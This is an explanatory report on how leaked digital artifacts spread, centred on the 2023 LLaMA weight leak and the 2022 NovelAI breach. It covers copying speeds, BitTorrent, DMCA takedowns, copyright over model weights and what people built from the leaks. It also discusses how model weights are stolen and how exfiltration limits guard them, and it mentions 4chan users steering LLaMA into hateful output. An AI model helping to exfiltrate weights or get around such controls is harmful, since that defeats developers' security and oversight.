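# What happened after valuable compact digital artifacts leaked, and what it predicts for model weights

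## What a compact digital artifact is and how copies spread

A compact digital artifact is a file, or a small set of files, that holds most of the value of a costly project and that anyone with access can copy in full. Examples include source code, signing keys, game engines and the weights of AI models. Copies of all four have leaked through break-ins, careless uploads and insiders, and the owners have tried with varying success to get them back. These leaks are the main evidence on what would happen if the weights of a much stronger AI model leaked.

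### Four kinds of artifact

Source code is the text that programmers write and that other software turns into a running program. Companies usually ship only the compiled version, a long string of machine instructions that a person can barely read. A rival or an attacker would rather have the source because it shows how the program works and where it is weak, and is far easier to change. Writing it can take a large team years, but half a million lines, at about 40 bytes each, take up only 20 megabytes.

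A signing key is a secret number that a manufacturer uses to compute a signature for each program it releases. The customer's device holds a matching public number and uses it to check the signature before running the program. Generating a signing key takes a moment. The expensive part is everything that trusts the key, meaning all the phones, consoles and computers already in people's homes that will accept whatever the key's holder signs. A leaked key keeps working until its owner manages to revoke it, which means telling devices or software to stop trusting it. Decryption keys, which unlock scrambled content, are similar and can be as short as 16 bytes.

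A game engine is the software that a video game runs on. It draws the scene, simulates the physics, plays the sound and handles controller input, and a studio may build many games on the same one. An engine usually consists of source code and editing tools for making levels and characters, so a leak can give outsiders much of what a studio uses to make games, as well as one of its products.

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns in training. With a little software, they are enough to run it. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, interviewed 32 experts on how to protect weights. It treated weights as the combined result of everything expensive about training: computing power, data and improvements to the algorithms. It cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both models from 2023. *Mistral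 debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026) reported that the French company Mistral trained a model with a trillion parameters (individual weights) over roughly two months on 4,000 Nvidia processors, which would have taken a single processor more than 600 years.

Reproducing a model from scratch would take all of those inputs, but using stolen weights takes much less. RAND listed two requirements: the model's architecture, which a thief might work out from the structure of the weights, and enough computing power to run the model, which RAND put at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a fragment of a word). These are the artifact's complements, the other things a person must have before a copy is useful. Complements vary a good deal between artifacts. A decryption key requires almost nothing besides the content it unlocks, while a model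 with a trillion parameters requires hardware that few individuals own.

Not everything valuable in a software or AI company is compact in this sense. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND study, contrasts weights, which a company can isolate as discrete files on secured servers, with the know-how behind them. Know-how is spread across code, documents, chat messages and researchers' heads, and it can leak through a conversation. It is harder to guard than weights, but no single leaked file would reveal all of it. Access to a model's weights can also reveal some of the methods used to make it.

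### Size and copying time

The least time a copy can take follows from the size of the file and the speed of the connection:

T = 8S / B

Here T is the time in seconds, S the size in bytes and B the speed in bits per second. The 8 converts bytes to bits. For a model of one terabyte (10¹² bytes) on a connection of one gigabit per second (10⁹ bits per second), T is 8 × 10¹² / 10⁹ = 8,000 seconds, or about 2 hours 13 minutes. Real transfers are somewhat slower because of network overhead and because the slower end limits the speed.

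| Artifact | Typical size | Least copying time at 1 gigabit per second |
|---|---|---|
| 128-bit decryption key | 16 bytes | about a tenth of a microsecond |
| 2,048-bit signing key, saved as text | about 1.7 kilobytes | about 14 microseconds |
| Source code, half a million lines | about 20 megabytes | 0.16 seconds |
| Game engine with source and tools | roughly 10 gigabytes | about 80 seconds |
| Model with 7 billion parameters, 16 bits each | 14 gigabytes | just under 2 minutes |
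| Model with 1 trillion parameters, 8 bits each | 1 terabyte | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Kimi K3, 2.8 trillion parameters | 1.56 terabytes | 3 hours 28 minutes |

Most of these sizes are round figures, and the one for game engines is only an order-of-magnitude estimate because it depends on how much tooling and artwork is included. The last row gives the size of a real file, reported by Willison (2026) in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* when the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026. Kimi K3 is an open-weight model, meaning its developer lets the public download its weights. The file is smaller than the parameter count might suggest because of quantisation, which means using fewer bits for each weight. Moonshot stores the weights in a 4-bit format, according to hfviewer's *Kimi K3, previewed* (2026). At 16 bits per weight, the model would take up 5.6 terabytes.

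RAND argued that these sizes offer some protection because an unauthorised copy of several terabytes is easier to notice or block than a small one. If a company limits outgoing traffic from the servers holding its weights to 10 megabits per second, stealing a terabyte takes more than nine days, which gives security staff some time to respond. Such a limit doesn't protect a key, which a thief could write on a slip of paper. Once a copy is outside, the owner no longer controls the connection speed, and size slows further spread only a little.

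### BitTorrent

How easily a file spreads depends partly on how people share it. BitTorrent splits a file into pieces, which downloaders upload to one another. *The BitTorrent Protocol Specification* (Cohen, 2008) explains that this lets the original source serve very large numbers of people with only a modest increase in its load. Each piece has a short fingerprint, called a hash, that lets every downloader check that the piece arrived unaltered. Early versions relied on a tracker, a server that told downloaders where to find each other, but *DHT Protocol* (Loewenstern and Norberg, 2008) describes a way to divide that directory among the users' own computers, so that "each peer becomes a tracker". With no central host to remove, the file stays available as long as the people still sharing it have all the pieces between them.

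One server with a gigabit connection, sending complete copies of a one-terabyte model one after another, would need roughly 93 days to make a thousand. If instead everyone who has a copy passes it on to one new person every 2 hours 13 minutes, the number of copies doubles each time and passes a thousand within a day. That assumes fast connections and people who are willing to keep sharing, and many people are not. An unpopular torrent can die without anyone attacking it, because the last people who hold the file switch off their computers. How long a leak lasts on BitTorrent therefore depends heavily on how many people want it.

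### Notice and takedown

Owners of leaked files mostly turn to copyright law. The usual instrument is the takedown notice under the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, or DMCA. U.S. Code's *Title 17* sets out the procedure, which for a site that stores users' files runs as follows:

1. **Notice.** The copyright owner, or an agent, sends the host a signed notice that identifies the work and the location of the copy. The sender must state a good-faith belief that the use is unauthorised, and must swear to have authority to act for the owner.
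2. **Removal.** The host must act "expeditiously" to remove the material or block access to it, and must promptly tell the user who posted it. The statute sets no number of hours.
3. **Counter-notice.** The user may reply, under penalty of perjury, that the removal was a mistake or that the host took down the wrong thing. The user must give a name, address and telephone number and accept the jurisdiction of a US federal court.
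4. **Wait and restoration.** The host puts the material back no sooner than 10 and no later than 14 business days after the counter-notice arrives, unless the original sender reports having gone to court to stop the user.

Even when a user has a good case, the material therefore stays offline for at least two weeks. A user who did post leaked material would have to lie under oath and give a home address to file a counter-notice, and few people try. TorrentFreak's *DMCA Notices Took Down 31,151 GitHub Projects Last Year* reports that GitHub, the largest site for sharing source code, processed more than 2,000 notices in 2024, and that senders withdrew or users contested only 41 of them. The other notices weren't necessarily all correct, because contesting one is risky and many users may not think a copy of somebody else's project is worth the risk.

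The procedure covers only copyright. GitHub handles complaints about sensitive data through a separate process, so a company that has leaked a password or a key may need a different route from one that has leaked its code. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 512 of Title 17* also notes that a host "is never obligated to comply", wherever it is. Hosts comply because doing so gives them a safe harbour, which protects them from paying damages for what their users post. A host in a country without such a system may see no reason to comply.

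Even in the United States that incentive has weakened. In March 2026 the Supreme Court ruled in *Cox v. Sony* that an internet provider is liable for its customers' piracy only if it encouraged the piracy or offered a service made for it. Knowing about the piracy and continuing to serve those customers is not enough. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026), two justices who agreed with the result warned that providers now have little reason to keep following the DMCA. But one copyright lawyer, in Bloomberg Government's *Cox’s Supreme Court Win Damaging—Not Fatal—to Copyright Owners*, thought the Court still cared how a platform responds to notices. GitHub welcomed the ruling but has kept its takedown process.

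GitHub also has its own rule for forks, which explains some of the very large takedowns in the record. A fork is a copy of a repository (a project's folder of files) that a user makes through the site. The original and all its forks make up a fork network. GitHub used to disable every repository in a network whenever it disabled one of them. It stopped in 2014 because a fork may differ a great deal from its parent, and began requiring copyright owners to name each fork they objected to (GitHub, *A Better DMCA Process*).

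New forks of a popular leak appear faster than anyone can list them, so GitHub makes an exception for networks of more than 100 repositories. The sender of a notice may review a representative number of forks and swear to a belief that all or most of the forks infringe to the same extent as the parent. GitHub may then disable the entire network without investigating the forks itself, which makes the process fast and indiscriminate. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that one such action disabled more than 8,100 repositories after the source code for Anthropic's Claude Code leaked in 2026. The rule covers only copies made with GitHub's fork function. If someone downloads the files and uploads them as a new project or to another site, the owner has to find that copy and send another notice.

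This also affects how to read removal statistics. GitHub took down 47,228 repositories in 2025 in response to 2,661 notices, or nearly 18 per notice, according to TorrentFreak's *GitHub Reports DMCA Takedown Record and Surging Anti-Circumvention Claims*. But two months accounted for about half of the total, which suggests that a few notices targeted very large networks of forks. In the first half of 2024, the number of projects removed almost tripled from the previous half-year, to 18,472, and GitHub's *The nuances and challenges of moderating a code collaboration platform* attributes most of the increase to a single takedown. A large removal count mainly measures how many people had forked a project and doesn't show whether the file was still available elsewhere.

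### Public leaks, private theft and the cases nobody hears of

Everything so far concerns the public leak, a release without permission that anyone can download. In a private theft, the taker keeps the copy or passes it to a few buyers. The owner of a publicly leaked file soon learns of the leak and can send notices to the hosts, and outsiders can count the mirrors. After a private theft, there may be no mirrors or hosts to find, and the owner may never learn that the file was taken. A public leak reaches far more people, but most of them have few resources, while a private thief may be a government with the hardware and staff to make full use of the file. A private theft can also become a public leak if a thief who fails to find a buyer decides to publish.

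Three questions apply to every case, whichever kind it is:

- **Speed:** how soon were there copies that the owner could no longer reach?
- **Removal:** after the notices and lawsuits, could an ordinary person still get the file?
- **Users:** who did something with it, and which complements did they need?

The cases available for answering these questions are the famous ones, and leaks become famous for reasons that directly affect the answers. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 files leak. Twenty spread widely, and the owners get the other 80 taken down before many people notice. If the press reports 90% of the leaks that spread widely and 5% of the others, a reader would know of 22 leaks, 18 of which spread widely. The reader would conclude that about four leaks in five spread widely, when the true figure is one in five.

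So well-known cases probably overstate how fast a typical leak spreads and understate how often removal works. The record also very likely overrepresents hobbyists and researchers, who tend to publish what they build from a leaked file, and underrepresents criminals and intelligence services, who have strong reasons to keep their use secret.

Nobody knows how many thefts stay hidden. When RAND compiled a list of ways to steal model weights, it found no public evidence of a real attack for a few advanced methods that some states use. It included these methods because several of its experts testified that such attacks had taken place. As of 2024, RAND counted only one irreversible leak of the most capable AI models, or arguably two, including Meta's LLaMA in March 2023.

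## The LLaMA weight leak of March 2023

The LLaMA leak, which RAND counted as irreversible, is unusually well documented because one of the people who spread the weights kept notes. Meta, which owns Facebook, announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023 as a family of language models with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters. It gave the weights only to researchers and officials approved case by case, under a non-commercial licence. A week later, somebody posted a BitTorrent link to the weights on 4chan, an anonymous message board. According to Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, no major technology company's proprietary AI model had leaked to the public before.

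People wanted LLaMA because it was good for its size. Meta claimed that the largest version was competitive with the best models of the day, and that the version with 13 billion parameters beat OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on most benchmarks. A 13-billion-parameter model needs far less memory to run than one the size of GPT-3, so many more people could use a leaked copy.

### From 4chan to a public mirror

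Most reports, including CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*, date the 4chan post to Friday 3 March. Tech Newsday's *Meta’s LLaMA leaks* (2023) dates it to Thursday evening, Indian time, and names the poster as a user called "llamanon". Within days, several torrents were circulating, and someone had filed a request on Meta's GitHub page for the model, asking the company to add a torrent link to the instructions.

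Shawn Presser, an independent AI researcher, then made the weights much easier to get. Presser gave an interview to The Verge on 6 March and later published the text as shawwn (2023). That text and Presser's time-stamped notes on GitHub (*llama-dl*, 2023) allow a reconstruction of events almost by the hour.

Presser started the torrent, saw that it would take more than 16 hours, and looked through the files that had already arrived. One of them contained the private download link that Meta had sent to the leaker, who had apparently included it by accident. The link still worked, and it delivered the weights from Meta's servers at up to 220 megabytes per second. Presser was experimenting with the model within about half an hour, and then published the link in a small GitHub project called llama-dl so that anyone could download the weights with one command.

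Meta shut off the link within about two hours. Presser recorded the closure at 2:43 a.m. Central time, probably on Sunday 5 March, and left a party to copy everything to R2, Cloudflare's storage service. The notes record a complete mirror at 3:58 a.m., which suggests the job took about 75 minutes, though Presser remembered 90 in the interview.

Presser chose R2 because it doesn't charge for downloads. Most storage companies bill the customer for every gigabyte downloaded, so giving away a large, popular file is expensive. At an illustrative 5 cents per gigabyte, a thousand full downloads of LLaMA would cost nearly $12,000. Using R2 removed that cost, which would have been the main reason for an individual to stop distributing the weights. The announcement of the new mirror had more than 140,000 views by the time of the interview, and Presser assumed that thousands of people had downloaded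 the weights.

Presser gave the exact size of the four models as 235,164,838,073 bytes in an updated version of the notes, shawwn's *llama-dl*. This agrees with the parameter counts, since 118 billion parameters at two bytes each come to 236 gigabytes. Rearranging the transfer formula T = 8S / B as B = 8S / T gives the average speed implied by each reported time.

| Transfer of all four models | Reported time | Implied average speed |
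|---|---|---|
| Presser's torrent download | more than 16 hours | under 33 megabits per second |
| The torrent as Presser measured it on 4 March | about 6 hours | 88 megabits per second |
| Download through Meta's own link | 19 minutes 21 seconds | 1,620 megabits per second |
| Copying to the Cloudflare mirror | 75 to 90 minutes | 350 to 420 megabits per second |
| Download from the Cloudflare mirror | 98 minutes 13 seconds | 319 megabits per second |

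The times are believable. Few home connections in 2023 could upload at 350 megabits per second, but rented servers routinely could, and Presser tested the mirror from a server in Chicago. The two torrent figures differ, but both may be right, because a torrent speeds up as more people finish downloading and start sharing.

Closing the link therefore lengthened the download from about 20 minutes to a little over an hour and a half. By then the torrent had been circulating for well over a day, and everyone who had finished downloading it had a complete copy that Meta couldn't reach. Presser thought Meta could identify the leaker by matching the link in the torrent against its list of approved users. That might have discouraged the next leaker, but it wouldn't have recovered the weights.

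### What Meta managed to remove

Meta had begun asking hosts to remove copies by about 6 March. Clément Delangue, who heads Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models, posted a staff notice that Meta had requested the removal of a user's LLaMA repository, and warned people not to upload the weights. Vice reported that the repository was on GitHub, but it may well have been on Hugging Face, since Delangue shared the notice. According to *Runaway LLaMA*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, users had put the model on both sites.

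The largest removal came two weeks later. On 20 March an agent for Meta (2023) sent GitHub a takedown notice that named one repository, llama-dl. The agent stated that all or most of the repository's forks infringed to the same extent, so GitHub applied its rule for large fork networks and acted against all 403 repositories.

GitHub took down 403 copies of the llama-dl project, which contained only a page of notes and a short script for downloading the weights. The 235 gigabytes of weights were on Cloudflare's servers, so Meta would have had to go to Cloudflare to get the mirror taken down. The notice also arrived 15 days after the mirror went up, and anyone who had run the script in the meantime kept the weights.

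Copies elsewhere lasted much longer. Someone had already copied llama-dl to a private code server outside GitHub's fork network, and that copy survived with Presser's original notes. On Hugging Face, the repository *llama 65b* offered the full weights of the largest model and recorded 8,166 downloads in one month. Its owner asks people to use it only if Meta has approved them and they have lost their copy or had trouble converting it. Some of those downloads were probably legitimate, and download counts also include repeat visits and automated systems.

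People were still adding copies months after the leak. TheBloke, a prolific uploader, published *LLaMA-65B-GGUF*, a quantised version in a file format that didn't exist until August 2023. It is harder to establish how long the original torrent remained active, but few people would have needed it once they could download the same files from a large commercial host. LLaMA never really became unavailable to ordinary users with a good connection.

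### Does copyright protect model weights?

Meta assumed in its notice that it owned a copyright in LLaMA, and Presser disputed this. Presser published a draft counter-notice dated 31 March 2023, with the name and address left blank. It gave four grounds: Meta had trained the model on public data, nobody owns facts and ideas, the model's expression of those ideas is inseparable from the ideas, and weights are functional. The first ground is weak because text publicly available online usually still belongs to somebody. The fourth has more serious support.

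Presser seems to have filed a counter-notice. Plagiarism Today's *3 Count*, summarising a Business Insider article, reported that the affected user filed one, arguing that copyright didn't cover the material. It also reported that GitHub restored the material and that Meta apparently took no further legal action. This account is second-hand, and the text Presser filed may differ from the draft. The account is consistent with SourcePulse's *llama-dl by shawwn*, a directory entry from about three years after the project began, which links to llama-dl on GitHub and lists 4,143 stars (GitHub's version of bookmarks).

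The restoration didn't settle who was right, since a host restores contested material by default when the owner doesn't sue. Meta had reasons not to sue. It would have been taking an individual to court over an untested legal question, and the defence would have drawn attention to how Meta obtained its training data. Presser had compiled Books3, a collection of pirated books that Meta used to train LLaMA.

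In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, Henderson and Lemley (2024) argue in detail against copyright protection for model weights. Their first argument is about authorship, since US copyright requires a human author. The US Copyright Office compares prompting an AI system to instructing a commissioned artist, which doesn't make the instructor the author. Henderson and Lemley think training is similar, because engineers choose the data and the method, but an automated process sets the billions of weights, and no engineer decides what most of them should be.

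Their second argument is that weights are functional. Copyright law excludes any "procedure, process, system, method of operation" however it is written down, and weights are close to being a very long procedure for turning inputs into outputs. On this view, a rival who copies them has copied a method, and if any law covers methods, it is patent law.

One objection to both arguments is that American courts have protected compiled software since the early 1980s, even though it is also a long string of machine-produced numbers that hardly anyone can read. Henderson and Lemley reply that a compiler translates source code that a person wrote, so the compiled program inherits that person's expression. Weights have no human-written original. The reply seems right, but a developer who shapes a model's behaviour by hand in great detail might still be able to claim protection, and courts have not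 yet decided how much shaping would be enough.

Meta could have tried other routes to a copyright, none of them very promising:

- It could have presented the weights as a compilation of the training data, but AI companies own little of that data, and automatically collecting whatever is on the internet involves little of the creative selection that compilations need.
- It could have argued that the weights store copies of text that Meta wrote itself. Henderson and Lemley point out that this would help the authors and publishers who are suing AI companies, since their own claim is that models contain copies of their works.
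- It probably did own the software that it supplied for running LLaMA. Other people can write compatible software, though, and within days of the leak they had done so.

*Training Foundation Models as Data Compression* (2024) leaves open whether choosing the data, algorithms and settings is enough to make a trainer the author of the weights. It also considers the possibility that weights are a compressed copy of the training set, in which case the authors of the books and articles in that set would have the claim over LLaMA.

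Courts have said more about those authors than about developers. Knowing Machines' *Kadrey v. Meta* summarises a lawsuit in which the comedian Sarah Silverman and other writers argued that LLaMA was itself a derivative work of their books. The judge rejected that argument. In *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, Lemley and Cooper (2026) expect courts to find that a model contains a copy of a work only if someone can easily extract the work. Under that test, writers of a few heavily memorised books would have some claim over the model, but Meta would not.

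Without copyright, Meta's licence was also weak, because a contract binds only the people who agree to it. The approved researchers had accepted the non-commercial terms, but a person who used the torrent had made no agreement with Meta. As of late 2024, Henderson and Lemley knew of no AI developer that had gone to court to enforce its model's terms, whether for damages or an injunction.

Takedown notices still work in practice, because complying is the easiest response. Techyon's *Heretic has been served a legal notice by Meta, Inc* describes a later case in which a project that published modified Llama models removed all of them after a legal notice from Meta's agent, while complaining about how Meta had made the originals. The project also set up a mirror of its code in Germany and promised more. This account reposts a statement from Reddit, so it deserves some caution. Legal uncertainty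 about weights helps only users willing to contest a notice, and GitHub's figures show that very few are.

### Who used the weights, and who needed the leak

For about two days, LLaMA's largest model seemed to require a server with eight A100s, Nvidia's data-centre processors, which few hobbyists could afford. On 5 March Presser passed on a report from a reader who was running it on a single A100, rented for about $1.50 an hour, after storing each weight in 8 bits instead of 16. At one byte each, 65 billion parameters take up 65 gigabytes, and the A100 had 80 gigabytes of memory.

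Using the weights well also took knowledge. Early users complained that LLaMA wrote badly. Presser had the experience to trace much of the problem to the settings in Meta's sample code, which picked words too randomly and did nothing to stop the model repeating itself. Presser changed the settings and published the fix, which let everyone else get much better text from the same weights.

Georgi Gerganov removed a larger obstacle with llama.cpp, a program that runs LLaMA on an ordinary computer. Willison's *Running LLaMA 7B and 13B on a 64GB M2 MacBook Pro* describes getting the two smaller models to work on a laptop. At 4 bits per weight, 13 billion parameters need only about 6.5 gigabytes. By 14 March people had LLaMA producing about one token per second on an old Pixel 5 phone, according to Willison's *Stanford Alpaca, and the acceleration of on-device large language model development*.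 A month after the project began, llama.cpp had 19,000 stars on GitHub, according to justine (2023), a volunteer contributor whose group had just found a way to load the models 100 times faster with half the memory.

Gerganov didn't need the leak to write llama.cpp. The program contains none of Meta's weights, and anyone with approved access could have tested it. But Willison's instructions told readers to apply to Meta for the weights or use the torrent, and many of the hobbyists who tried the program would have had no research position to list on the application. Without the leak, llama.cpp would probably have started as a useful tool for a few thousand academics.

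On 13 March, a Stanford University group announced Alpaca, a version of the smallest LLaMA model that followed instructions (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023). The original model only continued whatever text it was given, so a user who typed a question might get more questions back. The group trained it further on 52,000 examples of instructions with good answers, for less than $600 in total. In preliminary tests, Alpaca behaved much like text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model that the public could use only through OpenAI's servers.

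Meta had designed its approval process for people like these. The group released its code but held back the weights while it talked to Meta, according to *Runaway LLaMA*. The leak let people outside universities repeat the experiment. Alpaca-LoRA, an independent project for training LLaMA in a similar way, later collected 19,000 stars.

**Vicuna.** A research group with members at several American universities announced Vicuna on 30 March. The group trained the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model on ChatGPT conversations that users had shared on a website. LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023) puts the training cost at about $300. The group reported that Vicuna reached more than 90% of ChatGPT's quality, as judged by GPT-4, but called this test "fun and non-scientific", so the number deserves little weight.

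Vicuna could also have relied on approved access, and its makers tried to respect Meta's licence in an ingenious way. FastChat, the group's software project, distributed only the differences between the two models:

Δ = V − L

Here V stands for Vicuna's weights, L for LLaMA's and Δ for the file that the group published. A user who already had LLaMA could add Δ to L to get Vicuna, but Δ was useless on its own. Stanford later published Alpaca's weights in the same form, according to the European Open Source AI Index, which lists the copyright status of the underlying LLaMA weights as unclear. The method depends on the original being hard to get, but anyone could download LLaMA from a torrent, so publishing the difference amounted in practice to publishing the whole model.

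**The 4chan chatbots.** The clearest case of use that depended on the leak was on 4chan. Siegel (2023) describes it in *'RedPilled AI'*, an article for the Global Network on Extremism and Technology, which researches extremists' use of the internet. Within two weeks, 4chan users were sharing setup guides for the model and posting screenshots of its antisemitic output. Some built characters that imitated members of groups they despised, and others made bots that wrote violent pornography.

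Meta would hardly have approved applications for any of this, but the leak wasn't the only way to do it. Siegel found that some users had built their characters with Character.AI, a commercial website. The programmer Alfredo Ortega, a 4chan user, connected LLaMA to the chat service Discord as a bot nicknamed BasedGPT, which people prompted into hate speech. Ortega maintained that the download had been legitimate. Siegel also writes that users bypassed built-in safety features, but this probably overstates what they did. The original LLaMA models hadn't been trained to follow instructions or refuse them, and would continue a hateful text about as readily as any other.

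In November 2024 Reuters reported that six Chinese researchers, some of them at institutes under the Chinese army's Academy of Military Science, had built ChatBIT, a question-answering tool for military use, on a Llama model with 13 billion parameters. Meta responded that the army had no permission to use its models and that this version was outdated.

ChatBIT should not be counted as a result of the leak. The researchers published their paper in June 2024, when Meta had been offering a successor model of the same size to the public for almost a year. A military institute could have downloaded that model, or a Chinese one, without using the 2023 torrent. Meta would presumably have refused such an applicant in March 2023, but by 2024 no approval was needed.

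### The senators' letter and Llama 2

Meta didn't change its approach in the days after the leak. It told Vice that some people had tried to get around the approval process, but that it still thought its approach balanced responsibility and openness. *Meta's large language model leak awakens debate* (Guzman, 2023) also reported that the company would keep sharing its research.

Three months later, on 6 June 2023, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the senior Democrat and Republican on the US Senate's subcommittee for privacy and technology, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta. They argued that Meta had released LLaMA with too few safeguards and should have expected it to spread, and they asked what it had done beforehand to assess the risks. In one example, they said LLaMA had written a message in which somebody pretends to be a person's son and begs for money, which ChatGPT had refused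 to write.

On 18 July, 137 days after the torrent appeared, Meta released Llama 2 in sizes from 7 to 70 billion parameters. Meta described it as open to "individuals, creators, researchers and businesses of all sizes". Users had to accept a policy that banned certain high-risk uses, and Meta later pointed to that policy when a US government agency asked about the dangers of open models. It is uncertain whether the leak caused this decision. Meta had leaned towards openness before March, but the leak had also shown how much outsiders would build on its models without pay.

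LLaMA's history after Meta released Llama 2 on 18 July 2023 is much less informative about the effects of the leak. From 3 March until that release, a person without Meta's approval needed the leak to get a model of this quality from Meta. Afterward almost nobody did, so a scam or weapons project that appeared in 2024 with "Llama" in its description is very little evidence of what the leak made possible.

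### The forecasts of harm

Observers made different predictions in the week of the leak. CyberScoop expected that people could easily use LLaMA for spam and disinformation, but would need a fair amount of technical skill to adapt it for worse purposes, such as writing malware. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution observed that malicious people could now get the model while most of the public still couldn't. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, worried less about spam than about the number of capable models in circulation, since each one raised the chance that somebody would find a dangerous ability. The Verge's *Meta's powerful AI language model has leaked online* also described an opposing camp that believed wider access would make AI safer.

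Presser predicted that a clever research group would turn LLaMA into something like a personal ChatGPT, probably within two years. Stanford announced Alpaca a week after the interview. Presser also expected LLaMA to do little harm, because using a language model to hurt people takes talent, dedication and time that most criminals lack. Presser recalled that similar fears about GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, had come to nothing. Presser allowed one exception: automated phone calls that trick old people into giving up their bank details.

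The general forecast of AI-written spam was right. Researchers at Columbia University and the University of Chicago, working with the email-security company Barracuda, estimated that AI had written 51% of the spam in Barracuda's data by April 2025. Their method distinguishes AI text from human text but can't identify which model wrote a message. The rise also followed the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, three months before the LLaMA leak, so it is hard to attribute to one model.

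When investigators have identified the model behind a misuse, it has often been one other than LLaMA. In July 2023 the security company SlashNext described WormGPT, a chatbot that its maker sold to criminals for writing phishing emails. It ran on GPT-J, a weaker model that anyone could download since 2021. Henderson and Lemley cite OpenAI's reports that foreign governments had used its services for influence campaigns, and a lawsuit by the city of San Francisco over websites that used open image generators to make sexual pictures of people without their consent.

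However, misuse of LLaMA is harder to detect than misuse of OpenAI's services. OpenAI can search its logs for suspicious customers, so it finds and reports some of those who misuse its services. Meta has no logs of what a criminal does with LLaMA on a rented server, and a phishing email doesn't show which model wrote it. The shortage of known LLaMA scams is therefore only weak evidence that few took place. It is stronger evidence that there was no sudden wave of new and unusual attacks in the spring of 2023, because email providers and victims would probably have noticed one, whatever software had caused it.

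A better reason to think the leak added little to spam and phishing is that criminals already had alternatives. ChatGPT was free. It refused some requests, but a convincing scam email can look exactly like an honest one, so a user seldom had to reveal the purpose. LLaMA offered criminals privacy and no refusals, but in March 2023 using it took a good deal of work, and it wrote no better than ChatGPT.

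## The NovelAI and Miqu weight leaks

Meta gave LLaMA to approved researchers for free, so it lost no sales when the model leaked. NovelAI's image model, which had leaked five months earlier, was part of a paid service. NovelAI's owner, Anlatan, formed in June 2021 and ran a subscription service for writing stories with AI. In early October 2022, it added a generator for anime-style images. NovelAI's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes the product as an "anime image generator and storytelling tool".

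### The breach of October 2022

NovelAI built its image model from Stable Diffusion, an open-weight model from Stability AI that turns written descriptions into pictures. According to imaginAIry's *Q&A with Emad Mostaque*, the transcript of a session with users on 10 October 2022, training Stable Diffusion took 150,000 processor-hours. That comes to about $600,000 at the Amazon price quoted by Mostaque, then head of Stability AI. NovelAI got the trained model for free and could charge for what it added, which was further training on anime pictures and the engineering that made this training work well.

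NovelAI described the engineering in detail in a blog post that October. Stable Diffusion had learned from square crops, which often cut off people's heads and feet, so NovelAI sorted its training pictures into groups by shape and trained on one group at a time. It also raised the prompt limit from 75 tokens to 225. Mostaque said the company had been about to publish its code, probably the following week, when somebody stole it.

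NovelAI announced that an intruder had broken into its code repositories on 6 October. Somebody then released a torrent containing the image models, small add-on networks for steering them, and source code for the service. Each model was small. Mostaque described Stable Diffusion as a two-gigabyte file, which takes 16 seconds to copy at one gigabit per second.

People were running the model at home within days. On 10 October, novelai.dev's *新闻* ("News"), part of a Chinese guide for hobbyists, noted that the most popular interface for Stable Diffusion now started on a laptop graphics card with 4 gigabytes of memory. On 11 October it recorded a new setting that made pictures generated at home look close to those from NovelAI's website. LLaMA's users needed llama.cpp to run the model without expensive hardware, but many people already had the complements for NovelAI's model because Stable Diffusion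 had been public since August.

Removal began to have some effect about two weeks after the breach. According to the guide's log for 19 October, links to various models were failing, and the entry includes a request for backups from readers with spare capacity. A few days later, users reported that a Chinese service, apparently Baidu, seemed to be blocking NovelAI's model.

Anlatan also sent formal notices, including two to Google on 12 November about leaked weights that people were distributing through Colab, a Google service for running programs on Google's processors from a web browser. Colab mattered because it let people without a suitable graphics card run the model. In one notice, Anlatan complained that Google's form wouldn't accept a Colab address, so it had to give a Google Drive address instead. Hugging Face's public *takedown-notices* list includes a notice from NovelAI dated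 22 November.

On 30 November Anlatan complained to GitHub about a repository with download links for the leaked software and a copy of the company's server code. According to the notice (GitHub, 2022), this was the second time Anlatan had caught the same user distributing its model and code. The fork network was too small for GitHub's rule on large networks, so Anlatan listed all 23 forks individually. Before acting on the notice, GitHub contacted some or all of the owners and gave them a chance to make changes. By then, eight weeks after the breach, people who wanted the weights had had plenty of time to download them.

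### The AUTOMATIC1111 dispute

The interface in the guide's log is usually called AUTOMATIC1111, after the pseudonymous programmer who wrote it. It lets people with no programming background run Stable Diffusion from a web page on their own computers. Soon after the leak, the programmer added support for hypernetworks, the add-on networks that had come with NovelAI's models.

NovelAI uses "hypernetwork" to mean a small neural network that adjusts signals inside a larger one without changing the larger one's weights. NovelAI's version acts only where the image model connects the words of the description to parts of the picture. The company had started working on hypernetworks in 2021 and found that they could teach a model a new style or subject from a few examples, sometimes better than ordinary further training could. AUTOMATIC1111's new feature let people use the leaked hypernetworks at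 home too.

According to novelai.dev, Mostaque accused the developer of using stolen code. The developer replied that the function came from older open-source work, published on 21 December 2021, and that NovelAI had copied code from AUTOMATIC1111. Moderators of the Stable Diffusion community on Discord then asked the developer to remove hypernetwork support, because NovelAI's engineers believed that anyone who wrote it must have seen their source code. The developer refused, saying the code was original and hypernetworks weren't unique to the leaked model, and the moderators banned the developer.

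Mostaque defended the ban in the question session. He said that Stability AI didn't support stolen code, partly because of legal liability, and that its own weights had leaked earlier when it shared them with academics. He acknowledged that NovelAI had copied some code under an open-source licence, but said it had removed the code and apologised as soon as somebody pointed this out. The decision relied on messages that were never made public, so outsiders can't fully check it.

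The developer seems to have had the stronger argument about copying. A function published in December 2021 can't have come from a theft in October 2022, and copyright doesn't protect the general idea of a hypernetwork. But a program has to match the internal layout of NovelAI's files to load them, and in October 2022 the leak was the obvious place to learn that layout. The feature's code could therefore be original and still depend on the leak.

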